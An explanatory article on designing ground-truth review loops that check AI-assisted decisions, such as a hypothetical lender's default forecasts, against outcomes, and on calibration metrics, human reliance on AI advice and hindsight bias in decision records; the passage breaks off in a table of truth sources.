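# Ground-truth review loops for AI-assisted decisions: design, cost and effect on calibration

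## What a ground-truth review loop is and what it corrects

A ground-truth review loop is a standing process for checking past AI-assisted decisions against the right answers, and using the results to correct both the system's stated confidence and the confidence of the people who work with it. "Ground truth" means the best available determination of the right answer, reached after the decision and independently of it, such as whether a borrower repaid or whether a biopsy found a tumour. The practice is older than modern AI. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) note in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* that researchers and practitioners have been checking probabilities against events for many decades.

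A review loop has to cover many decisions because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a system's confidence was justified. If the system gives a loan a 4% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the forecast may still have been right, since about four in a hundred such loans should default. To check the 4% figure, reviewers have to record many such forecasts and count how many of the loans defaulted.

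A hypothetical lender receives 2,000 loan applications a month. An AI system estimates each applicant's chance of default, and a loan officer approves 1,500 applications and refuses 500. The system predicts that 4% of the approved loans, or 60, will default. Twelve months later, 90 have defaulted, or 6%.

On the day of each decision, the lender records the system's probability estimate, the officer's own view and the officer's choice. After twelve months, it checks its payment records to see which loans defaulted and compares the 90 actual defaults with the 60 forecast. It corrects the errors this comparison reveals, then repeats the process with the next month's loans, because the correction may also be wrong. The loop has two difficulties. The lender never learns whether the 500 refused applicants would have repaid, and by the time the first month's results are in, it has approved some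 18,000 more loans using the same system.

### Approval beforehand and review afterwards

Many organisations already have a person check an AI system's output before acting on it, but this check does a different job from a review loop. An officer who must approve each loan can catch a mistyped income or a forged payslip, because those errors are visible at the time. The officer cannot tell whether 4% is the right estimate, because nobody knows yet. If the officer and the system both regard some kind of employment as safer than it is, the officer will keep approving those loans and the approval procedure will never reveal the error. Review comes too late to stop a bad loan, so it is useful only for the loans that the lender has yet to make.

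American bank supervisors make a similar distinction for whole models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal agencies, validation generally takes place before a bank first uses a model. "Outcomes analysis", which can continue long afterwards, compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes, and a persistent gap may call for recalibration. Banks do not face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring the guidance, and the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because they considered it too new and fast-moving. The guidance extends outcomes analysis to expert judgement where a model's design relies on it, but this does not test whether a loan officer's confidence in the finished model fits the record.

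The EU's AI Act goes further for the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must have a monitoring system that actively collects and analyses performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime. This duty also concerns the system rather than its users, so a provider could meet it in full and leave users as overconfident as before.

### Three confidences that can each be wrong

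The lender's 90 defaults contradict the system's 4% figure. The same decisions also depended on how much the officer trusted the system and how much they trusted their own ability to judge a borrower.

Errors in stated confidence are easy to find in current models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that, in question-answering tests for AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave answers with about 98% stated confidence, and about 82% of those answers were right.

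The officer's trust in the system is an attitude. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from reliance, which is what the person does with the advice. People who report more trust do not always rely on a system more sensibly. Trust still matters, because very few users can inspect how a complex system works. Lee and See argued in *Trust in automation*, their 2004 review, that trust guides reliance when a full understanding is impractical. "Trust calibration" usually means bringing trust into line with the system's actual performance, and *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) uses the term in that sense.

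Ma and colleagues define over-reliance as following the system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting that advice when it is right. These definitions suit tasks with a clear right answer, but they need care when the advice is a probability. If an officer approves a loan with a predicted 4% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the officer has followed wrong advice by this definition, though approving the loan may have been a good decision. The lender therefore has to define over-reliance as a pattern across many loans.

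Self-confidence needs a separate test. Suppose an officer believes that 98% of the borrowers they approve will repay. The lender can check that belief only against the officer's own record, and only if it asked for the estimate before the outcome was known. Ma and colleagues measure people's self-confidence with the same diagrams and error measures that statisticians apply to models, so one set of tools works for all the stated probabilities in the loop.

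The three confidences also affect one another. In a randomised experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI system displayed, and that the shift could persist after they stopped working with the AI. The shift made most participants' self-confidence less accurate. An overconfident system can therefore leave its users overconfident even after the system is fixed.

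Correcting the system's forecasts can introduce errors into the decisions people make with them. Suppose the lender's officers have learned over the years that defaults run 50% above the forecast, so they mentally adjust 4% to 6%. If the lender then recalibrates the system to 6% without telling them, they will read 6% as 9% and start refusing good borrowers. The loop therefore has to return its results to both the system and the people. Experimental evidence suggests that people need this feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), participants matched their reliance to an AI adviser's accuracy only when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. That feedback came much faster than the lender's, which takes twelve months.

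### Calibration and discrimination

A set of forecasts has good calibration when events happen as often as the forecasts imply. Among all cases with a forecast of about 80%, the event should occur about 80% of the time. The simplest check compares averages. Write $p_i$ for the forecast in case $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over $n$ cases the gap is the average forecast less the share of cases in which the event happened:

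$$\text{gap} = \bar p - \bar y, \qquad \bar p = \frac{p_1 + \dots + p_n}{n}, \quad \bar y = \frac{y_1 + \dots + y_n}{n} .$$

Statisticians call this calibration-in-the-large, the term that Hoessly (2025) uses in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. The lender's gap is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02. It is negative because the system predicted too few defaults, which means it was overconfident about repayment. It implied that 96% of borrowers would repay, but 94% did. Medical statisticians often prefer the ratio of observed to expected events, one of the measures that Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) review in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Here it is 90/60, or 1.5. The ratio is the better guide for a lender that has set aside money for 60 defaults, because a difference of two percentage points makes the error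 look slight.

Averages can conceal errors that cancel out. A system might underestimate defaults among the self-employed and overestimate them among salaried staff, and still get the total right. A reliability diagram reveals some of these errors. The analyst sorts the cases into bands by forecast, then plots each band's average forecast on the horizontal axis against the share of its cases in which the event happened on the vertical axis. Well-calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. If the lender's system had given every approved loan a 4% forecast, its diagram would be a single point, at 4% on the horizontal axis and 6% on the vertical.

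In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. They discarded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its average stated probability was 61.7%, but it resolved 9 of the 87, or 10.3%.

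| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Every band falls far below the diagonal. The gap may be exaggerated, because the model chose the problems by its own estimates, and a list compiled that way will tend to collect problems it had overrated. The top band holds only one problem, which is too few to support a conclusion. The choice of bands can change the picture in larger sets too. Dimitriadis and colleagues redrew the diagram for one set of rain forecasts in Niger with nine, ten and eleven bands and got three drastically different results. They propose an algorithm that sets the bands from the data, so at least the person drawing the chart doesn't choose them.

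In the same table, the model's success rate rises with its stated confidence, except for the single problem at the top. The model therefore shows some discrimination, which is the ability to rank likelier cases above less likely ones, whatever the probabilities attached. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the event happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Khaitan and colleagues' model scored 0.714, so a mathematician could have used its probabilities to decide which problems to try first, even though the probabilities themselves were badly wrong.

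Discrimination depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it does not measure calibration. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. The unaltered model was also miscalibrated. Its AUROC was 0.91 on 894 patients, but malignant tumours were 23% more common than it had predicted.

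A model can also have good calibration but no discrimination. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) observes that this happens when a model gives every case the overall average, or base rate. If the lender's system gave every loan the correct average of 6%, its estimates would be accurate for the portfolio as a whole but useless for telling one borrower from another.

### Why one score is not enough

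The lender can't use accuracy, the most familiar single measure of performance, to choose between a 4% and a 6% default forecast. Accuracy is the share of cases the system got right, and under either forecast the system would predict repayment for every loan and be right 94% of the time.

The Brier score takes the probabilities themselves into account. It is the mean squared gap between forecast and result:

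$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Zero is the lowest possible value and lower is better. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by stating the true probability, so exaggeration does not pay. That is a real virtue, and it does not prevent the following result. With every loan at 4%, the 90 defaults each contribute 0.96² and the 1,410 repaid loans each contribute 0.04², which gives

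$$\frac{90 \times 0.9216 + 1410 \times 0.0016}{1500} = 0.0568 .$$

With every loan at the correct 6%, the score is 0.0564. Defaults ran 50% above forecast and the score moved by 0.0004.

This follows from Hoessly's algebra, in which a forecast that misses the true probability by $e$ adds only $e^2$ to the expected score, so an error of 0.02 adds 0.0004. For rare events, almost any plausible error is small in absolute terms, even if it is large relative to the true probability. For the mathematical conjectures, by contrast, the stated chances were too high by about 0.51, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on every problem would have earned.

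The score can also change when the forecasts are no worse. If 4% of the lender's borrowers had defaulted, as forecast, its Brier score would have been 0.0384. Most of the rise from that to 0.0568 comes from the higher default rate, which makes individual outcomes harder to predict. Someone watching the score from month to month could mistake a change in the economy for a fault in the system, or the other way round.

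A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates these influences. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives it in this form, with the cases in bands $k$ of size $n_k$, average forecast $\bar p_k$ and observed rate $\bar y_k$, and with $\bar y$ as the overall rate:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(\bar p_k-\bar y_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2 \;+\; \bar y(1-\bar y).$$

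The first term measures miscalibration. The second measures how far the true rates differ between bands, and it is subtracted, so better discrimination lowers the score. The third depends only on how common the event is. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that the formula is exact when forecasts take a few distinct values and only approximate when they vary continuously. It is exact for the lender, whose score is 0.0004 − 0 + 0.0564.

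The Brier score rewards discrimination as well as calibration, which complicates published comparisons. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and used the Brier score as its main measure of calibration. It reports that the most accurate model was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the best calibrated was Claude Opus 4.6. But both models scored 0.103 to three decimal places, and any smaller difference could reflect discrimination rather than calibration, so the ranking is weak evidence. The paper's signed gaps are more informative. They show that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, which a Brier score cannot show because squaring removes the sign.

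The Brier score could mislead the lender in the same way. Suppose the lender tries another system, which forecasts a 2% default rate for 1,000 of the approved loans and 8% for the other 500, again making 60 expected defaults. Of the 90 actual defaults, 30 are in the safer group and 60 in the riskier one, so the true rates are 3% and 12%, and defaults are 50% above forecast in both groups. The Brier score is 0.0006 − 0.0018 + 0.0564 = 0.0552, which is lower, and therefore better, than the score for forecasting the correct average of 6% for every loan. A manager could sensibly choose this system for its score, since it can tell safer borrowers from riskier ones and the lender can correct its probabilities later, but a budget based on its uncorrected forecasts would cover only 60 of the 90 defaults.

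## Why confidence does not correct itself in daily use

Loan officers' experience does not replace a review loop. They use the system every day and eventually hear about the defaults, but each one sees too few loans to tell that a 4% forecast is too low. An officer who approves 100 loans at that forecast expects four defaults. If the true rate is 6%, there is still about a 28% chance of seeing four or fewer, in which case the officer will have no reason to doubt the forecast.

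More loans would solve that problem but leave another, which the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth described in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978). They wanted to know why people stay confident in judgements that predict poorly, even after years of practice. Much professional judgement consists of selecting people for jobs, university places or loans. The selector sees how the accepted candidates turn out but seldom learns about the others. The success rate among those accepted depends on the quality of the judgement, how common success is among all the candidates, and what share of them are accepted. If most candidates would succeed anyway, most of those accepted will succeed even when the judgement is worthless.

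Of the lender's 1,500 approved borrowers, 1,410 repaid, or 94%. If 470 of the 500 refused applicants would also have repaid, their rate would be 94% too, and the officers would have done as well by choosing at random. If only 300 of the 500 would have repaid, then 1,710 of the 2,000 applicants were good risks, or 85.5%, and the officers' selection raised the rate to 94%. The officers see the same 1,410 repaid loans in both cases, and they will probably feel equally sure of their judgement.

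Einhorn and Hogarth also observed that people rarely look for evidence against a rule they already use, so an officer is unlikely to ask what became of the refused applicants. Acceptance can also help cause the predicted success. For example, a borrower the system rates as safe may get a lower interest rate, which makes the loan easier to repay.

In *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (2015), Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer call a learning environment "kind" if the setting in which people acquire information closely matches the setting in which they use it, and "wicked" if it doesn't. A weather forecaster's environment is kind because the forecast doesn't affect the weather, and the next forecast concerns the same sort of weather. The lender's officers have a wicked one because they learn from approved borrowers but apply the lesson to all applicants. Berger, Burton and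 colleagues (2026) point out in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* that delay and noise make learning harder, and the officers face both.

### Following an adviser without seeing the answers

Experiments can remove the selection problem and the delay, and test whether people can judge an AI adviser just by interacting with it. Jones and colleagues ran four such experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants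 accepted its answer.

The table shows the share of participants who adopted the AI adviser's answer in that fifth conversation, in three of the experiments. "Unsure" participants discussed a question on which they had low confidence, and "confident" participants discussed one they had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%.

| Participants | Correct answers shown after each conversation? | Adviser previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
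|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The unsure participants came from two separate experiments, with 123 and 128 students, so something other than feedback might have differed between them. The confident participants are better evidence because they were all in one experiment, with 420 students, in which Jones and colleagues randomly assigned who would see the correct answers. Those who saw the answers followed the reliable adviser more often than the unreliable one, by 67% to 21%. Those who did not see them couldn't tell the good adviser from the bad one, and their figures were 38% and 48%. That gap could easily be chance, so it gives no reason to think that people prefer a bad adviser.

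But the adviser was wrong in that last conversation, so the 67% of participants who followed its advice gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. They had learned from the feedback that the adviser had an excellent record, but not how to recognise its errors. Matching trust to a track record is useful, but it still leaves people exposed to a generally good adviser's occasional mistakes.

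Participants without feedback did notice some errors. In the first four conversations, an adviser arguing for right answers persuaded 83% of the people in the unsure group who disagreed with it, while one arguing for wrong answers persuaded 53%. Afterwards, participants also judged that the always-right adviser had been wrong less often than the others. Yet by the fifth conversation they followed an adviser that had argued for wrong answers as often as one that had argued for right answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to reject a particular claim but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. A loan officer might likewise overrule the system on one odd application and trust it as before on the next.

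Confidence also rose without any gain in accuracy. In the experiment with unsure participants and feedback, average confidence in the last answer rose from 21 to 76 on a 0–100 scale during the conversation, while the share of correct answers fell from 51% to 47%.

In the remaining experiment, Jones and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers and showed everyone the correct answers. In the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for the humans, so trust in the AI was high before it had any record. By the last conversation, 90% of participants followed an AI that had always been right, but only 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. If people start out trusting an AI system this much, familiarity alone is unlikely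 to make them more careful, because in these experiments it took evidence of mistakes to lower their trust.

Participants had five short conversations in one sitting, with no payment for correct answers, and the researchers had instructed the adviser to defend falsehoods. People might do better over months of real work, but the errors there are much harder to see. Someone who cannot detect an adviser that is wrong every time has little chance of noticing default forecasts that are two percentage points too low.

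### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

People who don't learn whether a model was right can still compare its advice with their own opinions. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people judge a model by how often it agrees with them. They asked 301 people to predict, from the records of real speed dates, whether one person would want to see the other again, and didn't tell them any outcomes. The first 20 cases were ones on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and had mostly made the same prediction. Three versions of the model's advice matched the majority's prediction in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but every version was right in exactly 70%.

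All three versions then gave identical advice on ten more cases. Participants were more willing to follow the model if it had agreed with them in every earlier case than if it had agreed in only 40% of them, whether the advice was right or wrong. They also believed the model that had always agreed with them was more accurate.

They had picked the less useful model. The majority was wrong in six of the first 20 cases, and the model that always agreed with it made the same six errors. The model that agreed in 40% of cases was right in those six and wrong in six others where the majority was right. A second opinion is more useful when it comes from an adviser who tends to make different mistakes. If the lender's officers tend to make the same mistakes as the system, they will see each approval as further proof that the system is sound.

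Lu and Yin repeated the exercise with 466 new participants. After the first 20 cases, they told participants how accurate the model had been, either 50% or 80%, but not which predictions had been right. From then on, reliance depended mainly on that figure, and the model's earlier agreement no longer made a significant difference. A lender could produce a similar summary from its payment records, but it would describe loans from a year ago, while Lu and Yin's described the previous few minutes.

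Some research on human advisers is more encouraging. In an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), which Jones and colleagues describe, participants estimated the years of historical events with the help of advisers who each gave a best guess and a range. The participants learned to tell good advisers from poor ones without seeing the answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that they might have used several clues. A range as wide as 1100 to 2020, or a guess of 1450 for the US Constitution, would show that an adviser didn't know the date. A guess of 1778 would sound about right even to participants who could not have produced the date themselves.

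Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) also found that people could distinguish good advice from bad without feedback, because they put more trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them. This works if people's own answers are usually right, since a good adviser will then agree with them more often than a bad one. Jones and colleagues deliberately made this method useless. In the first four conversations, each participant had been wrong on half the questions, and the adviser disagreed on half. People who know their subject should therefore do better in ordinary life than the participants in Jones's study did.

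How much better depends on how often they are right when they feel sure. In Jones and colleagues' data, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, though the researchers had picked questions that many people get wrong. Agreement is also weak evidence when people and the system make the same errors, which is likely if a lender trained its system on its officers' past decisions. The clues that Yaniv and Kleinberger described are missing too. A forecast of 4% comes without a range and doesn't look absurd, and a loan officer can't recognise it as wrong the way a reader of history can recognise 1450 as wrong.

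### What outcome feedback adds

If people need to see outcomes to judge an AI system, studies that withhold outcomes may understate how well people work with AI. Berger and colleagues argue that this has happened. They re-examined Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Only 10 of the studies had a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. A typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

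The outcome that interested both groups of researchers was synergy, meaning how much better the person and the AI perform together than whichever of them performs better alone. To combine studies that used different scales, they expressed it as Hedges' $g$:

$$g = J\,\frac{\bar x_{\text{together}} - \bar x_{\text{better alone}}}{s} .$$

The numerator is the difference in average performance, $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, and $J$ is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only for small samples. If an AI alone gets 78% of cases right, a person and the AI together get 76%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, then $g$ is about −0.2. A negative value means that the team would have done better by leaving the decision to its stronger member. The person may still have done better with the AI's help than alone.

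| Studies in which participants had | Synergy ($g$) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Outcome feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A 95% credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model. The interval for studies with feedback runs from a moderate loss to a moderate gain, so these data do not show that feedback produces synergy. Berger and colleagues estimate the difference between studies with and without feedback at 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69, and call the evidence tentative.

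The contrast is sharper when the AI explained its advice. Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly negative synergy, and adding feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can check them against outcomes. This is plausible because a fluent explanation can make bad advice look good, and someone who never sees the result can't find out that it was bad. But the estimate for explanations combined with feedback is based on only 24 of the 370 results.

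A more basic weakness is that none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose easier tasks or recruit keener participants. Berger and colleagues found that the pattern held when they checked the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, but they could not check for unrecorded differences.

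Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, assigned feedback at random in two experiments with 800 and 711 people. Participants estimated the chance that a speed-dating couple would want a second date, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. Some saw a chart of the factors behind the AI's estimates, some learned after each case what the couple had decided, and others got both or neither. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's estimate. Someone who starts at 30%, sees the AI's 70% and settles on 50% has moved halfway and scores 0.5.

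Feedback raised this score by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while the charts had no reliable effect. The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so moving towards it was usually sensible. These participants used feedback to trust a good adviser more, whereas in the study by Jones and colleagues the adviser was bad and feedback led participants to withdraw their trust.

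The gain in accuracy was smaller. Seeing the AI's estimates cut participants' average error by 14.6% without feedback or charts, 18.5% with feedback alone, and about 22% with both. The effect of feedback on accuracy was statistically significant in only one of the two experiments. Ahn and colleagues also did not find that feedback and explanations worked better together than their separate effects would predict. That counts against Berger and colleagues' reading of the 74 studies, although ten scored cases may have been too few for people to learn to use the charts.

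Seeing each result also had a drawback. When participants had moved towards the AI and ended up further from the truth, they trusted it less on the next couple and tended to make larger errors there, even though the AI was still the better forecaster after a miss. Ahn and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs confirming, but it illustrates the danger of judging a forecaster by one outcome.

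In all these experiments, participants learned the truth immediately or, at the latest, at the end of a batch of 20 cases. The experiments are good evidence that people need the truth to adjust their confidence, but not that delayed review works. The lender's officers would have to connect a result with a decision made a year earlier, when it is easy to blame the wrong thing, and no participant had to do that.

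### Developers who misjudged their own speed

One might expect skilled people doing their own work to do better than students in a laboratory, because they have years of practice and see results quickly. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for.

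| Effect of AI on the time a task takes | Change |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 when developers could use it, but they believed afterward that it had taken about 80. Their estimate of the time saved had changed by four percentage points after weeks of experience. The study was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, but even the lower end is inconsistent with the 20% saving the developers estimated.

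The developers had feedback on their work, since they knew when they had finished each task and had reported the times used in the analysis themselves. But a developer who fixes a bug with AI never learns how long the same bug would have taken without it, just as the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Making that comparison required random assignment and someone to add up the times.

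Becker and colleagues warned against applying the slowdown to other programmers or later tools, and METR's own follow-up supports that warning. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Its February 2026 update estimates that AI changed task times by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate AI's benefit. It also thinks developers were likely gaining more from the tools by early 2026 than a year before.

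The update makes the 19% slowdown a poor guide to current tools, but the developers were still wrong in 2025 about how the tools affected their speed. Their belief in a 20% saving is close to the new estimate for the returning group. If that belief is now true, it is because the tools improved. An unchecked belief can become more or less accurate over time, and the person holding it will not notice the change.

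METR distrusts its new figures mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and the pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. The comparison therefore left out the tasks on which AI might have saved the most time. An employer that gives the tools to everyone for every task has nothing to compare against, and has to rely on its staff's beliefs about their own speed.

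## Recording each decision and settling what counts as the truth

Nobody can check what people believed about a decision unless someone wrote it down at the time, so a review loop begins with a record. Suppose the lender's policy suggests refusing any applicant whose estimated chance of default is above 10%, and lets officers override the suggestion. A record for one application might look like this:

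| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input as seen | System: application form, three payslips and credit report, saved as they stood on 3 March 2026. Officer: the same, plus a letter from the employer |
| System version | Default model 2.3, refusal threshold 10% |
| System's answer and confidence | 11% chance of default; suggests refusal |
| Officer's answer before seeing it | 5% chance of default; approve |
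| Officer's answer after seeing it | 7% chance of default; approve |
| Reason for override | "Income looks low because she was on parental leave until February. Employer confirms she is back full time." |
| Date and rule for judging | 3 March 2027. Default means any payment more than 90 days late by then, according to the payment ledger |
| Outcome | Blank until 3 March 2027 |

The lender has to save copies of the input because files change. A reviewer who opens the borrower's credit report a year later may find missed payments that had not happened in March. The record also separates the system's input from what the officer saw. *Under-reliance or misalignment?* (Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, 2022) points out that people often have information about a case that the recorded data leave out. Without a record of the employer's letter, a reviewer would think this officer had overruled the system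 for no good reason.

The version matters because the lender may replace model 2.3 before it's time to judge the loan. If the records don't show which model produced which estimate, the lender may correct the new model for the old one's errors. For a language model, the entry should also include the instructions and settings, since changing either can change the answers.

The record gives the system's answer as 11% rather than "high risk", because nobody can check whether "high risk" came true as often as it should have. The officer gives one estimate before seeing the system's answer and another after. The first is the only evidence of how well the officer judges borrowers alone, and the change from the first to the second shows how much the officer relied on the system. This officer moved from 5% to 7% when the system said 11%, which is a third of the way to the system's figure and would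 score 0.33 on the scale that Ahn and colleagues used.

The judging rule prevents an argument over whether the borrower defaulted. If the borrower is 60 days behind in March 2027, people who disliked the override will want to call that a default, and the officer won't want to.

### Why the record has to come before the outcome

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it seemed beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide it into misremembering one's earlier judgement, believing the event was likely all along, and overestimating one's ability to predict.

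Distorted memory is the most direct threat to a review loop. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible results of President Nixon's 1972 visit to China, and did the same for his visit to the Soviet Union. After each trip, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates. For events the students believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, but this result could be due to chance.

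For the events that students thought had happened, a straight line summarises the typical answers:

$$\text{remembered probability} = 54 + 0.37 \times \text{original probability}.$$

A student who had said 20% would typically remember saying about 61%. The low end of the line is uncertain because few events that students had considered very unlikely happened. The bias appeared in 67% of students after two weeks and in 84% after three to six months. That difference is just short of statistical significance, but it is worrying for a lender that waits twelve months. An officer who gave a borrower a 5% chance of default, and then heard of the default, might sincerely remember having had serious doubts. A review that relied on such memories would make the officers look better calibrated than they were.

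Later work supports a moderate hindsight bias at most. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average correlation of 0.17, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) put the effect at 0.39 across 95 studies. FORRT's replication atlas, on its page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three attempts to repeat a classic 1975 experiment by Fischhoff. Two failed, and one, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60.

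Even a modest hindsight bias justifies the record, because telling officers to be honest about what they had thought is unlikely to be enough. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. It also contributes to overconfidence. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) explains that people who don't notice how much an outcome has changed their view underestimate how much they have to learn.

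Reviewers are open to the same bias. Someone who knows that the borrower defaulted will find warning signs in the payslips. To judge whether the officer's reason for the override was sound, the lender should ask a reviewer who can see the saved file but doesn't know the outcome.

### What an independent first answer costs

Most fields in the record take almost no work because software can fill them in. But officers have to record their own answer before seeing the system's, and that takes time.

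The best measurements come from radiology. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment* (Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of radiologists looking for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Radiologists who saw the AI's marks from the start finished 11.3% to 30% sooner than without AI. When they had to read the scan alone before seeing the AI's marks, they took 11% to 26% longer than without AI. An employer that asks for a first answer therefore pays for the extra time and also gives up the time AI would have saved. Accuracy may improve, however. Two of the studies compared the methods and found that radiologists detected about two percentage points more of the nodules when they read the scan alone first.

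How much longer it takes to work independently also depends on the person. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* tested marks made by radiographers, not by AI. One radiologist took 12.4 minutes per scan working independently and 8.6 with the marks in view, while another took 7.0 and 6.9.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays of dogs for 33 kinds of finding. Some saw the AI's answers at once, while others had to give a provisional diagnosis first. Both groups took about the same time. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds when it disagreed with them. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so sticking with their own answer was often a mistake. Asking for a first answer can therefore change the final decision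 as well as the record of it.

The lender can limit both drawbacks by asking officers for a first answer on only a random sample of applications. If an application takes 20 minutes and the question adds 11% to 26% to that time, asking it on all 2,000 applications would take 73 to 173 hours a month. Asking it on 200 would take 7 to 17 hours. The software has to pick the 200 before an officer opens the file, or officers will find reasons to skip the awkward ones. The other 1,800 records will lack a first answer, but they will show how officers normally use the system.

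A hospital or lender could instead hide the AI's output for a set period. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, 11 radiologists read chest X-rays with AI for two months and without it for another two. They averaged 13.3 seconds per image with AI and 14.8 without. Switching the AI off shows clearly what people can do alone, but nobody gets its help during those two months, and the record for each case has no AI-assisted answer to compare with the unaided one.

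### Four ways of finding the right answer

The last field in the record needs a source of truth. For most loans, the lender can wait to see what happens, but other decisions need another method.

| Source of truth | Speed | Cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural outcome, such as a default | Months or years | Low if records exist | Luck affects single cases, and some outcomes never appear |
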